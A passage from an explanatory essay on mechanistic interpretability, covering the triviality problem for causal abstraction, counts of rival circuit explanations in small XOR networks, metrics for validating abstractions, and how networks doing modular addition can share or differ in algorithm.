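This change is reversible, and the first two coordinates always add up to the network's output. The base has coordinates (2, 4, 1). Swapping in the source's product gives (20, 4, 1), which converts back to activations of 1, 20 and 3. Network D adds these and outputs 24, as predicted. The same calculation works for every pair of such inputs, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent. The algorithm fits perfectly even though the network never multiplies, because the alignment map does the multiplication.

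The premises do exclude some cases. Network A gives the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) the same hidden activations, although b + c is 5 for the first input and 4 for the second. This violates the second premise, and no map can align network A with "add b and c first". But Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random real-valued weights satisfies the second premise with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They consider the third premise reasonable in practice, though in theory a language model with a large vocabulary could have tokens it can never rank first.

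### The rock that computes everything

Philosophers have known a version of this problem for decades. On one early view, a physical system performs a computation if we can map its states to the computation's states so that the sequences match. Suppose a rock passes through three physical states as it warms in the sun, and a program goes from state 1 to state 2 and back to state 1. If we label the rock's first and third states "1" and its second state "2", the rock runs the program by this standard. Hilary Putnam and John Searle made arguments of this kind famous.

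David Chalmers replied that the computation's state should have several parts, each corresponding to a part of the physical system, with matching causal relations between them. Our labels for the rock don't meet this requirement, because they don't specify what would have happened if one part had been different. Geiger and colleagues point out that the new theorem is a stronger triviality argument, since it also applies to accounts with such causal requirements.

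We saw a similar trick earlier, when an observer could use a different map Φₜ at each time step. The map traced the system back to its starting state and ran the macro rule from there, which guaranteed agreement. Each layer of a network has its own map, which can trace the activations back to the input and do the same. Using the same Φ at every time step solved the problem for the urns, but we usually can't require one map for every layer of a network because the layers have different weights.

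### Aligning networks that can't do the task

The theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists. To test whether training can find one, Sutter and colleagues replaced the usual rotation with a reversible neural network.

They began with the task of comparing two pairs. When they used rotations, two of the three algorithms they tried became much harder to find in the network's third layer, as earlier researchers had reported. With the more powerful maps, accuracy for these two was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the choice of map. Accuracy also exceeded 80 per cent in networks with random weights, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

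They then tested small language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and outputs the other one. The maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they don't satisfy its fifth premise. But their activations still carry information about the sentence, and a map trained on the algorithm's answers can learn to use it.

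In the most informative experiment, Sutter and colleagues chose the algorithm each network would learn. If A, B and C are each true or false, then "(A and B) or (B and C)" always has the same value as "B and (A or C)", but the two formulas have different intermediate steps. They trained one network to use the first formula. In its second layer, rotations gave a perfect score for that formula and only about 0.75 for the other. They trained another network to use the second formula, and that formula again scored higher with rotations. With the more powerful maps, both formulas scored almost perfectly in both networks, so the test could no longer show which formula a network had been trained to use.

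Training did not always succeed. One algorithm for comparing pairs stores the first object, and its accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. The map reached 99 per cent accuracy on its training data when there were 1,000 examples, but no more than 55 per cent when there were 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues think the map was too small to represent the complicated function that the theorem requires.

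### Which maps should count?

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. These are convenient, and they also suit networks because later layers begin by taking weighted sums of activations, which makes information that lies along a direction easy to use. A linear map also can't multiply its inputs together, so this restriction excludes the absurd algorithm in network D. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model in which a variable of this kind has turned out to be non-linear.

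But they do describe small recurrent networks that store a list of symbols non-linearly, using a direction for each symbol and the size of the activation for its position. A researcher who allows only linear maps would miss this. Linear maps can also be too permissive. In the Pythia experiments, they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps may learn part of the task.

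Another reply is to prefer simple maps without requiring them to be linear. In the largest Pythia model tested, an eight-layer map worked at every stage of training, while simpler maps worked only later in training. The complexity of the simplest successful map is therefore evidence about the model. But it is hard to know how much complexity to accept for greater accuracy. Researchers had the same argument about probes, small networks that read information from activations, and Sutter and colleagues say it was never settled.

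A third reply is to require that the map work on new inputs. When the researchers tested sentences about giving that contained only names absent from the training sentences, they found no map that aligned the algorithm with the untrained Pythia model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear one fairly high. The earlier success with untrained models had apparently depended on using the same names in training and testing.

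Geiger and colleagues base their answer to the triviality problem on this idea. They grant that a network implements an algorithm whenever some reversible map aligns the two, but they deny that every such fact explains much. We usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in situations we haven't observed. For example, if a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces because she has learned a general algorithm, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down.

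Testing on new inputs exposes maps that have memorised examples, but it doesn't exclude every bad account. The map that finds multiplication in network D is a short formula that works for every input with a positive a, including new ones. To reject it, we have to examine what the map computes.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Competing accounts can also arise without powerful maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough that they could list its possible circuits. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Its task was XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

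They first looked for circuits by deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then searched for ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neuron's activations. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms. One computes "A or B" and "not both A and B", then checks whether both results are true. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks whether either result is true. They found 159 ways to locate these intermediate steps in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

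As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to locate an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to about four gates.

These totals overstate the number of different explanations of the network, since two circuits count separately even if they differ only by one harmless connection. But the two XOR algorithms do have different steps, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler circuits did not single out one explanation. The networks are tiny, and nobody can list every circuit in a language model. The researchers also examined the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in those layers.

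Whether this matters depends on the purpose, as it did for dictionaries of features. Any account that predicts the effects of the relevant changes is enough for controlling a network's output, but when several accounts score perfectly, we can't use the score to determine which one describes the steps the network actually takes.

### Testing the tests

A stricter measure of consistency would at least exclude some wrong accounts. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems, each with a known correct high-level account. One system was a gas of colliding particles, with the gas laws as its macro theory. Another was an old microprocessor, described by both its transistors and its logic gates. They then altered the systems or the accounts so that the two no longer matched,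 and checked which measures detected the mismatch.

Measures that only compared outputs or only quantified information were unreliable. Causal measures did best, but not equally well. In six smaller experiments with subtle faults, interchange intervention accuracy detected the faults in only two, while a new measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, detected them in all six.

The new measure intervenes on the macro variables, makes a matching change in the micro system and averages the gap between the two results. Unlike interchange interventions, it can use values that never occur naturally. It also disturbs the micro variables that the account leaves out, which should make no difference if leaving them out is justified. Without this step, the measure failed to detect two of the six faults. The same step would show that the theory that the lamp follows wire 2 is wrong, because disturbing the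 omitted wire 1 changes the lamp.

About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the faults, but rare errors require more. If an account is wrong on a fraction p of inputs, the number of tests needed is proportional to 1/p. For an error on one input in ten thousand, we would need about 30,000 random tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

The score also depends on which interventions we choose. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the example of swapping each variable with probability 0.1 or 0.5. If an account has three variables, a probability of 0.1 leaves all of them unchanged in 73 per cent of tests, and any account that predicts ordinary outputs correctly will pass those tests. Asiaee therefore wants researchers to state how they choose interventions and to give a margin of error. A simple method that works for any score between 0 and 1 needs about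 740 tests for a margin of 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, and more than 18,000 for 0.01.

None of this solves the triviality problem. The Causal Abstraction Error takes the map as given, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still make a map complicated enough to pass.

### Modular addition: one algorithm, different networks

So far one network has fitted several algorithms. The reverse also happens, as with addition modulo 7. This works like counting days of the week, starting again at 0 after 6, so 5 + 4 = 2.

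A network can do this by placing the numbers on a circle. Suppose network P puts each number n at n sevenths of a full turn. To add 5 and 4, it combines their turns, which gives nine sevenths, or two sevenths after a complete circle. This is the position of 2. The network doesn't need to measure angles, because it can multiply the points' coordinates:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

with a similar formula for the sine. It then chooses the number whose position is closest to the result.

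Network Q puts each number n at 3n sevenths of a turn. The number 5 is at one seventh and 4 is at five sevenths, which add up to six sevenths. Q puts 2 there, so the answer is the same. But Q uses different weights to convert numbers to positions. A little noise would also cause different mistakes, because the neighbours of 2 are 1 and 3 in network P but 0 and 4 in network Q.

Network R uses the same positions as P but combines them differently. It adds the two points' coordinates to get a new point (X, Y), then computes X² − Y² and 2XY, which are the coordinates of a point in the right direction. That point's distance from the centre is 4cos²((α − β)/2), so it depends on how far apart the original numbers are. The distance is 4 if they are equal and about 0.2 if they differ by 3. R still gives the right answer for every pair, but its margin over the other answers is about twenty times smaller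 when the numbers differ by 3 than when they are equal.

All three networks compute the sum modulo 7, so we can't infer from this description which positions a network uses or how it combines them, let alone its individual weights. Whether they share an algorithm depends on how much detail we include. P and Q also match at a finer level, because renaming every number n as 3n modulo 7 turns one into the other. R matches them if we describe only the direction of the combined point, but not if we also describe its distance from the centre.

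Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make the choice of level part of their definition of equivalence. They count two high-level accounts as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this without knowing the accounts, they make many variants of each network and test whether variants of the same network have more similar activations than variants of different networks. They allow linear conversions between activations in this comparison. A score near 1 means they can't tell the two networks' variants apart.

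They tried this on networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each, with different designs and weights. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm scored 0.01. So the scores reflected shared algorithms despite different weights, as well as the broader similarity between the sorting methods.

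Sun and Toneva tested trained models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. The average score was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found that the two families complete these sentences differently. Within the Pythia family, a model with 160 million parameters appeared to use the same algorithm as one with 2.8 billion.
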